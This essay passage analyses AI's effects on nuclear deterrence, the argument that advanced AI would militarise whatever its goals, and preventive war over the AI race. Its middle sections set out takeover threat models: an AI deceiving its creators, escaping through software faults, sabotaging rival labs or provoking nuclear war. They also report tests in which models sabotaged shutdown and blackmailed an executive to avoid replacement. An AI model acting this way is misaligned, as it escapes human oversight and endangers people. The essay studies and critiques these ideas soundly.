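Geist calls this optimism "tempered". In the NPR interview, he said AI's growing usefulness for deception was the development people should worry about most. He wanted governments to hedge against threats they don't yet take seriously, without becoming fatalistic.

### The attacker has to know that it may be wrong

The argument depends on the attacker being unsure rather than mistaken. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, hides 50 of them perfectly and puts 50 decoys in their place. An enemy that believes the decoys are real thinks it has found all 100 launchers, and attacks. The deception has failed to prevent war, although the 50 hidden launchers survive to retaliate.

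Deception therefore deters best when it confuses the enemy rather than convincing it of something false. A country might even want its rival to know that it uses decoys, as long as the rival can't tell the decoys from real vehicles.

The country doing the hiding must also trust its own concealment, because the doubt that makes an attacker cautious can make a defender act hastily. Geist and Blumenthal quote the political scientist Paul Bracken's remark that with deception "it is hard to prove it will really work". RAND held workshops with experts in 2017 and, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), concluded that even a modest improvement in AI's ability to combine data about missiles might substantially undermine a state's sense of security.

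Leaders and communication links have to survive as well. An attacker that cannot find the launchers may instead target the headquarters that would order them to fire. Geist and Blumenthal point out that deception can misdirect an enemy's strikes but does not protect against those that reach their targets.

Finally, the attacker must believe that it can still avoid war, because deception removes the hope of winning by striking first but not the motive to strike out of fear. If a president is certain that 100 enemy missiles are about to launch, and each would kill 300,000 people, a strike that destroys only half of them would save 15 million lives.

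### How concealment could buy time

A second reason to welcome better hiding is that, as Horowitz points out, states unsure their weapons would survive are the most tempted to automate. He explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that automation may offer speed and endurance but reduce reliability, which is a poor trade-off for a state whose weapons are already safe.

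The two arguments fit together because a country can keep an attack from destroying its missiles either by hiding them or by firing them within minutes of a warning. A passage on nuclear strategy quoted by the blog Isegoria describes survivability and warning time as partial substitutes that also compete for money. It says a fast-reacting force faces "an awful choice" between firing, which may start a war over a false alarm, and waiting, which may mean losing its weapons.

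If missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, a country with all its weapons in silos has to decide within that time whether to launch them. A country that expects 20 hidden launchers to survive can wait to see whether anything explodes, telephone the other government and still retaliate the next day, so it has little use for software that decides faster than people can.

Horowitz thinks this may explain why American officials sound unenthusiastic about using AI in the core of the nuclear system, while Russia, whose conventional forces are weaker, has explored uncrewed nuclear weapons.

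But Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, with missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. If such an arsenal doesn't reassure a government, better decoys may not either. Horowitz also argues that autocratic leaders often distrust their own soldiers and may want machines that cannot disobey an order to launch. Concealment would not remove this motive for automation. Dispersing launchers through forests could even deepen that distrust by putting more officers out of the leader's sight.

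### A war game that tests parts of both arguments

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game with 580 players in 115 teams to study how uncertainty affects nuclear decisions. Each team acted as the cabinet of a country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear power. Some teams had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, some had a weakness in their own, some had both and some had neither.

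Teams that feared for their own command systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but they were drawn to automation and to giving lower-ranking commanders authority to launch. This supports Horowitz's view that vulnerable states take more risks with control of their weapons.

These results only partly support Geist's argument. The greatest danger came from teams that could hack the enemy, because they became overconfident and attacked its nuclear forces more aggressively. Making attackers less confident should therefore help. But the researchers had built uncertainty into the hack, and players became overconfident anyway. Leaders with good reason to doubt their tracking software might become overconfident too, especially if they think they have learned to recognise the decoys.

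The game was about cyberattacks, not hidden launchers, and the players knew that no one would die. It is still better evidence than reasoning alone, because it shows how groups responded when the researchers varied the players' capabilities and the threats they faced.

Cyberattacks also show how concealment can weaken deterrence. A country that has secretly broken into a rival's command system can't reveal this, because the rival would fix the weakness. The rival therefore still thinks it can retaliate and refuses to back down, while the intruder thinks it can win. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* warns that such operations give states rational incentives to misrepresent the balance of power in a nuclear crisis.

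### One deception, two outcomes

A deception can prevent a first strike and then, two days later, help to cause one. Suppose a border war breaks out between a strong country and a weaker one that has 60 mobile nuclear launchers. The weaker country sends them into the forest with 180 decoys. To make the decoys convincing, its software has all 240 vehicles broadcast the radio messages that crews send when they prepare to fire.

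On the second day, the strong country's generals propose a disarming strike. They have 150 warheads available and can't tell launchers from decoys. Even if every warhead hits a different vehicle, they can expect to destroy only 37 or 38 launchers and miss the other 22 or 23. The president rejects the plan, as Geist would predict.

On the fourth day, a satellite wrongly reports a missile launch from the forest. Suppose that before the decoys appeared, analysts would have put the chance that an attack was under way at 1 in 1,000, and that the satellite is 100 times as likely to report a launch during an attack as at any other time. By Bayes' rule, the report would have raised the chance of an attack to about 9 per cent, and most analysts would have suspected a fault. But after two days of watching 240 vehicles apparently prepare to fire, they think the chance is 1 in 50, and the same report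 raises it to about 67 per cent.

The president now has a reason to approve the plan that looked foolish on the second day. If the attack were real, destroying 37 launchers before they fired would save about 11 million people. Radar would probably reveal the error within minutes, because no missiles would appear, but the president would have to wait to see that.

The weaker country could have avoided much of this danger by keeping every vehicle silent. The decoys would still have hidden where the launchers were, without making them seem about to fire. Any launcher that later prepared to fire would stand out, but a country that wants to deter an attack without provoking one should accept that drawback.

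### When deception reaches warning systems and leaders

A rival might also create false warnings on purpose. Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) describes synthetic content that shapes early assessments and crisis briefings. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) discusses using AI to make images of rocket launchers at chosen locations, which may remove the need for the mock airbases and dummy tanks that such deception once required.

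Geist told NPR that it remained "pretty difficult", at least for the time being, for an outsider to make the United States and Russia each believe that the other was attacking, because of how the United States confirms an attack. American operators compare data from satellites that detect the heat of a launch with data from radars that track missiles in flight. An outsider would have to fool both systems at once, with matching details.

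Checking warnings against radar protects better against a fake attack than against a false story about an enemy's plans, which radar cannot check. Polina Sinovets argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that Russian disinformation about a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material, risked a war between NATO and Russia in October 2022. Western governments rejected the story, but they had days to examine it. Dumbacher (2025), in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, argues that America's nuclear warning systems are not ready for AI.

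Deception can also hide a real attack. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that a first strike is more likely to succeed if the target's warning system misses it. The danger is greatest for a country that keeps its launchers in garages and plans to disperse them when a crisis begins, because a surprise attack could destroy them before they disperse. Geist and Blumenthal accept that better deception will help attackers in some circumstances and defenders in others.

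Someone can accept Geist's argument about hiding and still worry about deception, as Herbert Lin's writing shows. In his review of Geist's book, Lin calls it required reading for every strategic analyst. But he has also written three scenarios in which AI contributes to nuclear escalation by distorting leaders' perceptions, contaminating intelligence and confusing the signals that nuclear states send each other. These views are compatible because the review concerns whether weapons would survive, while the scenarios concern whether leaders would understand what was happening.

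Geist's theory makes these two matters hard to separate. According to Insight Turkey, he proposes a form of deterrence called "reconstructivism", which tries to change how an adversary interprets the world as well as what it expects to gain or lose. A government that influences its rival's thinking this way cannot be sure which conclusions the rival will draw in a crisis.

### Restraint that nobody believes

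Ending a crisis often requires one side to show that it is backing down. When the Soviet Union shipped its missiles out of Cuba in 1962, crews uncovered them on deck so that American aircraft could photograph and count them. If the Americans had thought that the Soviet Union could make perfect dummy missiles, the photographs would have reassured them much less.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that AI-generated disinformation will make de-escalation somewhat harder, but says better communication and warning tools could offset or even reverse this effect. It also notes that Cold War governments de-escalated under great pressure. That record is encouraging, but those governments usually had some evidence that both sides could trust.

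Arms control has the same problem, because each side agrees to limit its weapons only if it can count the other's. The first American-Soviet agreement to limit strategic arms, in 1972, therefore banned deliberate concealment that would stop either country from checking compliance with its own satellites and other surveillance. Geist and Blumenthal fear that even sincere efforts at transparency would fail in a deception-dominant world, because neither side could rule out that the other was showing it a convincing high-tech fake.

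Suppose a country has 100 launchers but its rival thinks there could be 300. The uncertainty helps deter a first strike, because the rival can never know that it has found all the launchers. But it also gives the rival a reason to build enough weapons to deal with 300. Geist and Blumenthal expect such uncertainty to lead to more vigilance, more spending and forces exhausted by constant readiness.

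A treaty can let countries count each other's mobile launchers without revealing where the launchers will go in a crisis. Under the 1991 START treaty, either side could ask the other to display mobile launchers in the open at a chosen base, where satellites could see them. The launchers could then return to patrol. This works if inspectors can tell a real launcher from a decoy at close range and if the country isn't hiding others elsewhere. AI-generated images would not fool an inspector standing beside a vehicle, but they could make satellite photographs less useful and increase the need for inspections.

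### What history and exercises can test

Past wars provide fairly good evidence that deception can protect weapons and mislead armies. During the Second World War, British planners persuaded Germany to expect the Allied invasion at Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy. Geist and Blumenthal note that the British planners worked haphazardly, so more systematic deception might achieve more. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq used decoys and often moved its Scud missile launchers. A survey commissioned by the US Air Force found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers.

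Neither case shows that deception prevents war, because the wars had already begun. The Cuban missile crisis is more relevant, and it suggests that deception can raise the risk of nuclear war. The Soviet Union had secretly sent about 40,000 troops to Cuba, far more than American intelligence believed, along with short-range nuclear weapons that could have been used against an invasion. American planners preparing to invade did not know that the warheads for these weapons had arrived, so the warheads could not deter an invasion but could have turned one into a nuclear war.

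Exercises could help answer some of the remaining questions. A country could show its own warning crews the decoys and false signals it plans to use in a crisis, without telling them that these were fake, and count how often they reported an imminent attack. It could also give commanders tracking data full of decoys and see whether they became more cautious or just more confident that they could spot fakes.

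No exercise can show whether a president who expected millions of deaths would wait for a second sensor to confirm the attack, or whether a government would trust the concealment of its nuclear forces enough to give up launch on warning.

South Asia may be the hardest test for Geist's optimism. Missile flight times between India and Pakistan are short, so hidden launchers are especially valuable there, but false signals are also especially dangerous. Çise Karadeniz, reviewing Geist's book for Insight Turkey, calls it seminal but finds that it has too little on South Asia and the Middle East and offers no specific policies for crisis management or arms control.

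## Would an advanced AI build up military power whatever its goals?

An AI that serves a government can help start a war by failing, misleading its users or frightening an enemy. An AI that pursued its own goals would pose a different danger. In their 2018 chapter *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI far more capable than people would build up military power almost whatever its goals. The argument is strongest for an AI with goals for the whole world and a real chance of controlling it, and much weaker for an AI with a limited task. Several philosophers also doubt that the usefulness of power shows that an AI would seek it no matter what it had to sacrifice.

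### Means that suit almost any end

A robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone switches the robot off, so it has a reason to stay on, even if nobody gave it that goal. Staying on is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning it is useful for achieving almost any final goal.

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later listed five "convergent" goals that would help an AI achieve a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, protecting its goals from change, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom also defended the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final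 goal. If that is right, high intelligence alone would not make an AI kind.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) treats words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors, since the argument requires only that an AI acts as if it had goals, which it could do without having feelings.

### From large goals to weapons

Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that militarisation is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning that it would help an AI achieve many different final goals. They define militarisation as acquiring ways to kill opponents or change their will without negotiating. Suppose an AI aims to make as many people as possible happy. Because its goal covers the whole world, it will clash with people, governments or other AIs with different goals. It can't rely on them to leave it alone, so it has to defeat or deter them, and it needs military power to do that. The same reasoning applies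 to an AI that aims to make paperclips.

A benevolent AI has a further motive to build up military power, because it must be able to reach people everywhere to protect them from harmful AIs. It would prefer not to hurt anyone, but it might calculate that a war would save more lives than it took. If it thought a rival AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, stopping the rival would save 80 million lives on average, so a war that killed 10 million would look justified. But the AI could easily overestimate the danger from an unfamiliar rival tenfold. If the true chance were 0.1 per cent, the war would save only 8 million lives on average, fewer than it killed.

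Turchin and Denkenberger extend the argument to AIs that don't try to maximise anything. Such an AI will either lose to better-armed rivals or concentrate on military strength until the struggle is over, much as civilians become soldiers in wartime. They also point to human movements that began with good intentions. Christian empires fought wars in the name of a religion of love, and the Soviet Union promised workers a better life but spent much of its wealth on weapons.

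### Whom would it fight?

Turchin and Denkenberger describe five kinds of enemy.

| Possible enemy | Why the AI might see a threat | What the AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Its creators | They could switch it off. | Trick them, or escape through a software fault |
| States | They hold most of the world's power. | Disable their nuclear weapons |
| Other AI teams | They could build a rival. | Erase hard drives, put errors into code or intimidate researchers with late-night calls |
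| Other advanced AIs | They may be equally strong and have conflicting goals. | Build weapons and prepare for war |
| Hypothetical rivals | Another AI, or aliens, might appear later. | Keep arming although no enemy is in sight |

How violent the conflict became would depend on the speed of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. After a very fast takeoff, one AI might be far enough ahead to disarm everyone without killing anybody. In a slow takeoff, several AIs of similar strength could appear, and each would need more destructive weapons to overcome the others.

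An AI early in its takeoff might be especially dangerous. It would have little time to find a clever plan and only the technology people already have. Turchin and Denkenberger think it might therefore choose something crude, such as provoking a nuclear war or releasing a simple biological weapon, to stop rivals from developing. But it would need its own power supply and a safe place to run, because a catastrophe that shut down power stations and computer factories could destroy it too.

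### How close would the race be?

A war between AIs requires a second AI to appear before the first has taken control. To show that this could happen, Turchin and Denkenberger imagine 1,000 teams that each succeed at a random time within the same year. They say the median time between the first and second success would be about eight hours.

That figure is close to the mean, not the median. The 1,000 successes divide the year into 1,001 intervals, which last 8.8 hours on average. The chance that the first gap exceeds a fraction *x* of the year is (1 − *x*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which gives a median of about 6 hours. This mistake hardly affects the argument, which depends more on the number of teams.

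| Teams | Mean gap | Median gap | Chance that the leader is more than a week ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 6.1 hours | almost zero |
| 100 | 3.6 days | 2.5 days | 14% |
| 10 | 33 days | 24 days | 82% |

Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that most of their roughly 1,000 teams work on narrow AI. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) estimated that there were roughly 100 AI teams and that about ten companies did most of the research. If only those ten companies could build an AI capable of takeoff, and a takeoff lasted a week, the first AI would usually finish before the second began. If a takeoff lasted three months, the first would finish before the second began only about 6 per cent of the time.

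Turchin and colleagues thought there were already enough teams for several fast takeoffs to happen at once. With ten serious competitors, that is unlikely unless a fast takeoff takes weeks rather than hours. This assumes the teams' successes are spread over one year. If they were spread over ten years, the mean gap would be about 11 months.

But real teams are not independent. They learn from each other's research, which makes them likely to succeed closer together in time, and a team that heard a rival had begun might launch its own AI too early. Inventors have sometimes finished almost simultaneously. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone within hours of each other in 1876, and their dispute ended in court. But people remember such races because they were close, so these cases may not be typical.

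### Two benevolent AIs at war

Giving AIs good goals might not prevent a war between them. Suppose one AI's main goal is human happiness and another's is human freedom. If they could verify each other's goals, they might cooperate or even merge. Some researchers suggest they could do this by showing each other their source code. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that an AI could fake the code, so each would have a reason to arm in case the other tried to shut it down.

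People could die in such a war even if neither AI meant to harm them. The computers running the AIs are in places where people live, and an AI spread across many hidden locations would be hard to attack precisely. Damage from the weapons could also spread to neutral countries.

In a worse case, each AI builds a doomsday weapon as a threat. One weapon might be set to go off unless the rival shuts down by noon, and the other to go off if anyone tries to shut its owner down. Disaster would then be hard to avoid. Turchin and Denkenberger also imagine an AI threatening to torture people because its rival cares about them. That threat is less convincing if the AI making it also values human welfare, because carrying it out would damage its own goal. A long cold war seems more likely than either. Both AIs would prefer peace but keep building weapons, and would risk a sudden clash like a flash war.

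### When preparing for war changes the goal

An AI that armed itself for a good purpose might never return to that purpose. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI can easily reuse the tools it already has to solve its next problem, so one equipped for violence may use force where negotiation would have worked. It could also keep finding possible enemies, including aliens it has never encountered, and put off helping people until it has dealt with every one of them.

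A very intelligent AI might foresee a ruinous arms race and limit its spending on weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that this could work if there were only one AI. If there were several, each might foresee the race and still be unable to stop it alone. In 1945, scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb warned of a nuclear arms race, but their warning did not prevent it.

### Why armed forces might get there first

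Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI that cooperates with its makers would usually win against one that rebels and then improves itself, as in many stories about dangerous AI. To escape, an AI must stay small and pay attention to the outside world, but to improve itself it needs large computers and a long time to work undisturbed. A cooperative AI doesn't have to hide, and engineers can restart it if an attempted improvement makes it crash.

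They expect the winning project to be military, because its owners would want to use AI to dominate the world rather than to solve "exotic math problems". These owners might also be unusually fond of power and risk, since more cautious people would refuse to launch such an AI, so even an AI that obeyed them perfectly could be dangerous.

However, cooperation would help a civilian company just as much as an army. Turchin and Denkenberger concede that companies and universities led AI research when they wrote and that armed forces have rarely paid for basic science. They reply that governments can take over a promising field, as the United States did with nuclear physics during the Second World War.

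If an army did build such an AI, the AI would have military power because its owners had asked for it, and most of the theory about convergent goals would not be needed to explain that power. Two armies could also create a danger that neither intended. If one army's AI has the task of destroying everyone outside an alliance and the other's has the task of destroying everyone inside that alliance, their targets together include all of humanity.

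In Stanisław Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation*, a character predicts that the United States and the Soviet Union will each hand strategy to an electronic brain. Each brain will first demand to be made bigger, and parliaments will lose control because debating the brains' requests takes too long.

### How much is true by definition?

Turchin and Denkenberger use "military" very broadly. The term covers deleting a rival's files, and also a frightening phone call to a researcher at night if it changes the researcher's will without negotiation. An AI that ever had to resist interference would almost certainly do something like this, so their conclusion is partly true by definition.

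The broad definition is useful because a cyberattack can disarm a country as surely as bombs can. But it combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that an advanced AI would find ways to stop others from interfering with it. The second is that it would acquire weapons able to kill millions of people. Only the second would make militarisation a route to global catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the first. An AI trying to avoid being switched off might hide copies of itself on distant computers and never build a weapon.

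The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that an AI would probably not build its own military infrastructure, because people would notice. It might instead seize existing nuclear weapons or make small biological ones, and a search for robot armies would not detect either.

### Goals with limits

The argument that an advanced AI would build up military power applies only to AIs with very large goals or a stake in their own long-term survival. An AI that schedules a railway's freight until the end of the year might benefit from a few more computers, but it would have little use for an army because conquering a country would take longer than its job.

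Even a small task can lead an AI to seek a large amount of resources if it insists on being certain that the task is done. Salib gives the example of an AI that must remove all the dust from one room. It might use a large share of the world's resources to check its work repeatedly, because there is always some chance that it missed a speck. Designers could avoid this by telling it to stop once it is 99 per cent sure, provided that it actually adopts that goal.

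Turchin and Denkenberger respond to the point about limited goals by arguing that an AI that doesn't seek to dominate the world will probably have little effect on it, while one that does could affect everybody. If each of 100 advanced AIs had an independent 1 per cent chance of having unlimited goals, the chance that at least one did would be about 63 per cent. The others might then have to arm in self-defence.

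This reply is reasonable, but it replaces the claim that an AI will arm itself whatever its goals with the claim that one ambitious AI could make the others arm themselves. That depends on whether the others can stop it some other way.

### Would fighting beat bargaining?

War destroys things both sides want, so two rational AIs should often prefer a deal. Suppose they dispute 100 units of resources. The stronger AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 units. If they fight, the stronger AI can expect 48 units (60 per cent of the remaining 80) and the weaker one 32. If they agree that the stronger AI gets 58 and the weaker one 42, each gets 10 more units than it could expect from fighting.

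The deal may fail if one AI is improving quickly. Suppose the stronger AI will have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war next year. It could then expect 72 units from fighting and would accept no less, leaving the weaker AI with at most 28. The weaker AI would do better to fight now, when it can expect 32, unless its rival can make a promise that will still be binding next year. Fast self-improvement would therefore make wars between AIs more likely, even if both understood how much they would lose by fighting.

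Bargaining also gives each AI a reason to arm, because the side more likely to win a war can demand more in a deal. Turchin and Denkenberger make this point in their argument, so the possibility of a deal is a stronger reason to doubt that AIs would go to war than to doubt that they would build up military power.

Arming doesn't always make an AI safer. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that claims about convergent goals need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Weapons illustrate why. Suppose an unarmed AI has a 10 per cent chance of being attacked and would not survive an attack. If it arms, its rivals feel threatened and the chance of war rises to 30 per cent, but it would win half the time. Its chance of survival falls from 90 to 85 per cent. Although the weapons would help it win a war, they would make it less likely to achieve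 its goal.

### What the mathematics shows

Several researchers have tried to prove that AI would seek power. The best-known result, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, relies on counting options. Suppose an AI can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, the AI has a 90 per cent chance of preferring to keep running. Turner and colleagues proved a more general version, then conjectured that such an AI would also tend to gather resources at others' expense.

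*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) shows why counting options can mislead. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown outcome with a "Dreamland" of 20 harmless states, in which the AI counts sheep in different ways and can never leave. Dreamland contains 20 of the 29 outcomes, so counting options implies that most AIs would choose it. If that seems absurd because the 20 states are all alike, then the number of options is not a good guide to what the AI would do.

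Thorstad also objects that training does not select goals at random. A man who meets an old woman at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her, but he isn't likely to commit a crime just because most of these options are crimes.

Tarsney (2025) defends a more cautious version of the claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and how reliably it can do so. If one position offers everything that another offers and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first. The result doesn't account for what an agent would have to give up to build an army, and real choices usually involve such tradeoffs.

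In those cases, there may be no general way to say which option gives more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A "shield" lets an AI rule out one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. A "sword" raises the chance of one outcome to 25 per cent and leaves the other nine at about 8 per cent each.

| What the AI wants | Chance of a good outcome with the shield | Chance of a good outcome with the sword |
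|---|---|---|
| To avoid one terrible outcome | 100% | 92% |
| To reach one excellent outcome | 11% | 25% |

An AI whose goals are easy to satisfy would choose defence, which could mean protecting its own computers, while one whose goals are hard to satisfy would choose attack, which could mean setting out to conquer. We can't predict which an AI will choose without knowing something about its goals.

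Tarsney concludes that the theory predicts most about AIs that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. It predicts much less in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power uses up resources and is risky. This is a problem for Turchin and Denkenberger. An AI close to absolute power has the clearest motive to take over but may need little violence to do so. Heavily armed AIs are more likely in a slow takeoff with many rivals, where the theory predicts least. They could reply that countries with no hope of ruling the world still arm themselves because they fear their neighbours. That is a good reply, but it depends on what the AIs believe about each other rather than on the usefulness of power in general.

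Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance. This bias could steer an AI away from war, because fighting is unpredictable, or towards it, because defeating a rival removes a source of uncertainty.

### A useful means need not be pursued

Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few rob banks, even when they could get away with it. Thorstad uses this example to separate three claims: that power would be useful to an AI, that the AI would seek power, and that it would seek so much that humanity permanently lost control of its future. The arguments for convergence mostly support the first claim, while the usual fears about AI depend on the third. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, partly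 because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

A global catastrophe could happen even if Thorstad's third claim is false. States that wanted only limited power have fought wars that killed millions, and an AI might do the same without trying to rule humanity.

Thorstad thinks the goals of modern language models are less likely to go badly wrong because the models understand moral reasons. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and explained why. Its answer is weak evidence of how it would act, since the models in Payne's simulated crises did not always do what they had announced. A model trained to win wars might also learn different priorities from one trained to help the public.

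### Would an AI want a stronger successor?

People who fear a takeoff assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so. Salib, a law professor, argues that it might refuse because the improved version could have different goals and be too powerful to stop, which is the same reason people worry about advanced AI.

Suppose an AI learned during training to make paperclips by bending metal, and came to value bending for its own sake. It trains a more capable successor on the same task, but the successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but by the first AI's values, it wastes metal that could have been bent. Similarly, in an experiment with a simple game, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, which required keys. When they later gave it more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

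Salib says that whether an AI improves itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the danger of doing so, improving AI, and ensuring that a stronger AI keeps the right goals. He thinks they will probably arrive in that order, because most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI, and nobody can yet guarantee its goals. An AI of roughly human ability would then stop and wait for a way to guarantee those goals, so progress would level off, "at least if AIs have their way".

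That condition matters because people can keep building stronger models whatever the existing ones prefer. Developers produced the jump in hacking ability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't refute Salib, but it shows how little his argument applies to AI that people improve.

Turchin and Denkenberger anticipated part of this argument. They expected an AI to face the same problem with its successor that people face with AI, and therefore to study AI safety. But they thought competition would push a military AI to build improved copies of itself anyway. Salib answers that AIs might cooperate better than people do, because there may be only a few of them and they might be able to read each other's code. The two sides disagree about whether AIs could trust what they read in each other's code.

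Even if Salib is right, some conflict would remain. He suggests that AIs might try to stop people from building stronger models by corrupting data, inserting errors into code or damaging equipment, which Turchin and Denkenberger would call military action.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* raises a doubt about both positions. It argues that a rational agent need not protect its current goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has that goal and so isn't failing to pursue it. If this is right, an AI might have no reason to fear a successor with new goals or to stop its creators from changing its goals.

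### What models have done so far

Experiments have found behaviour that resembles self-preservation, but no AI has built up military power for its own purposes. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a review that found strong evidence of AI systems exploiting badly written goals. In one case, programs that lost points for being killed in a video game learned to crash the game just before they lost. The review found no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking, and suggested that systems were not yet sophisticated enough for it. That explanation may be right, but the absence of a behaviour is not evidence that it will appear later.

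In tests in 2025, some AI models resisted being shut down or replaced. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Anthropic put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. In one version, Claude Opus 4 learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs.

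Neither test shows a general desire for power. The o3 model may have learned in training to finish tasks whatever got in the way, and Anthropic had deliberately left its models few other ways to reach their goals. The results do show that a model can resist people without being told to. But there were no reports that the agents that escaped from their tests in 2026 were gathering the means to fight.

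To build up military power, an AI would have to pursue a plan for months, gain money or computers, obtain weapons and hide all this from its owners, without being asked to do any of it. Existing tests cover only parts of this, such as breaking into a network on instruction or using an arsenal that researchers supplied.

In a better test, researchers would give an AI an ordinary long task, such as running a company in a simulated economy, where it could buy weapons but did not need them. They could then add rivals, vary how threatening they were and see when the AI began to arm. If it armed even without rivals, that would support the claim that militarisation is useful for almost any goal. If it armed only when threatened, reducing the threats might be enough to stop it from arming.

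### Peaceful alternatives

Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that making one AI safe is not enough, because someone else may build a dangerous one. They propose four alternatives to an AI that takes over the world by force, and later worked with Green to examine the difficulties of most of them.

The simplest response is to ban advanced AI everywhere. A ban might work by restricting something AI needs, such as computer chips. In 2019, Turchin and colleagues counted only about 200 chip factories in the world, but enough chips for advanced AI might already exist. Enforcement would take something close to a world government, with the power to attack laboratories that disobeyed. They thought countries would accept this only after a spectacular accident, and they rejected a permanent ban as unethical because it would give up AI's benefits.

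Another option is the "AI Nanny" proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people but unable to improve itself, and it would use worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Critics reply that making the Nanny safe would mean solving nearly all the problems of making a stronger AI safe. It would also need power over every country. If it took that power by force, it would be the kind of military AI it was meant to prevent. Countries would need to trust each other far more than they do now before they could agree to hand over that power.

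Designers could also build AIs that never change their goals or invent new subgoals. This might stop a particular AI from arming itself, but another team could gain an advantage by ignoring the restriction.

The remaining option is to have many AIs that keep each other in check. Turchin and colleagues compare this to an immune system, in which the combined intelligence of the group stops any member that starts to grow dangerously. They suggest AI teams could share their results so that nobody gets far ahead. But a single AI might release a deadly virus before the others could react, and openness could help a reckless team as much as a careful one.

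A balance of power also requires AIs to be closely matched, which makes war between them possible. In the earlier example, the leader among ten teams is usually weeks ahead and may face no equal. With 1,000 teams, its lead shrinks to hours, so many AIs could restrain it, but many could also fight it. Adding teams would therefore make the world safer only if defense were easier than attack and the AIs could settle disputes without trusting each other's word.

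## Could the race for stronger AI itself start a war?

States could go to war over advanced AI before anyone has built it. A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it much weaker in a few years may prefer to fight now, while it still has a fair chance of winning. Political scientists call this preventive war. The risk depends on how much power leaders expect AI to give each state, and it exists even if the AI works as intended and has no goals of its own.

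### Why a declining state may fight

States face the same bargaining problem as the rival AIs described earlier. Both sides would be better off with a deal than a war, but nobody can make the rising side keep its promises. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that a declining state may therefore attack even if it never expects an invasion, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

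Suppose a declining state and its rival dispute something worth 100 units. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, but in a few years it will have only a 20 per cent chance and will have to accept a deal worth about 20 units. If its losses from the fighting would be 15 units, attacking now is worth 35 units (50 − 15), which is more than it would get by waiting. It does better to wait if those losses would be 40 units, because attacking is then worth only 10.

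Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, but it would have had good reason to break that promise once it was stronger. Even so, German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down. Their fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk war, but did not cause the war by itself. Fear of a rival's AI might similarly make leaders less cautious in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan.

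Powell (2006) showed that the danger depends on how large and fast the shift in power is, compared with how much a war would destroy. Suppose a war would destroy 15 of the 100 units, whoever won. If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of the remaining 85 units, or 42.5. If it waits, its rival will be able to expect 80 per cent of the 85 units from a war, or 68, and will accept no less. That would leave the declining state at most 32 units, so it fights now. If a war would destroy 25 units, the declining state could expect 37.5 units from fighting now and up to 40 from waiting, so the two sides could keep the peace. In this example, peace is possible only if a war would destroy at least about 23 units.

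If power shifted by 3 percentage points a year for ten years, instead of 30 all at once, the declining state could wait a year and still have nearly the same odds of winning a war. The tipping point would fall to about 3 units, and few wars cause losses that small.

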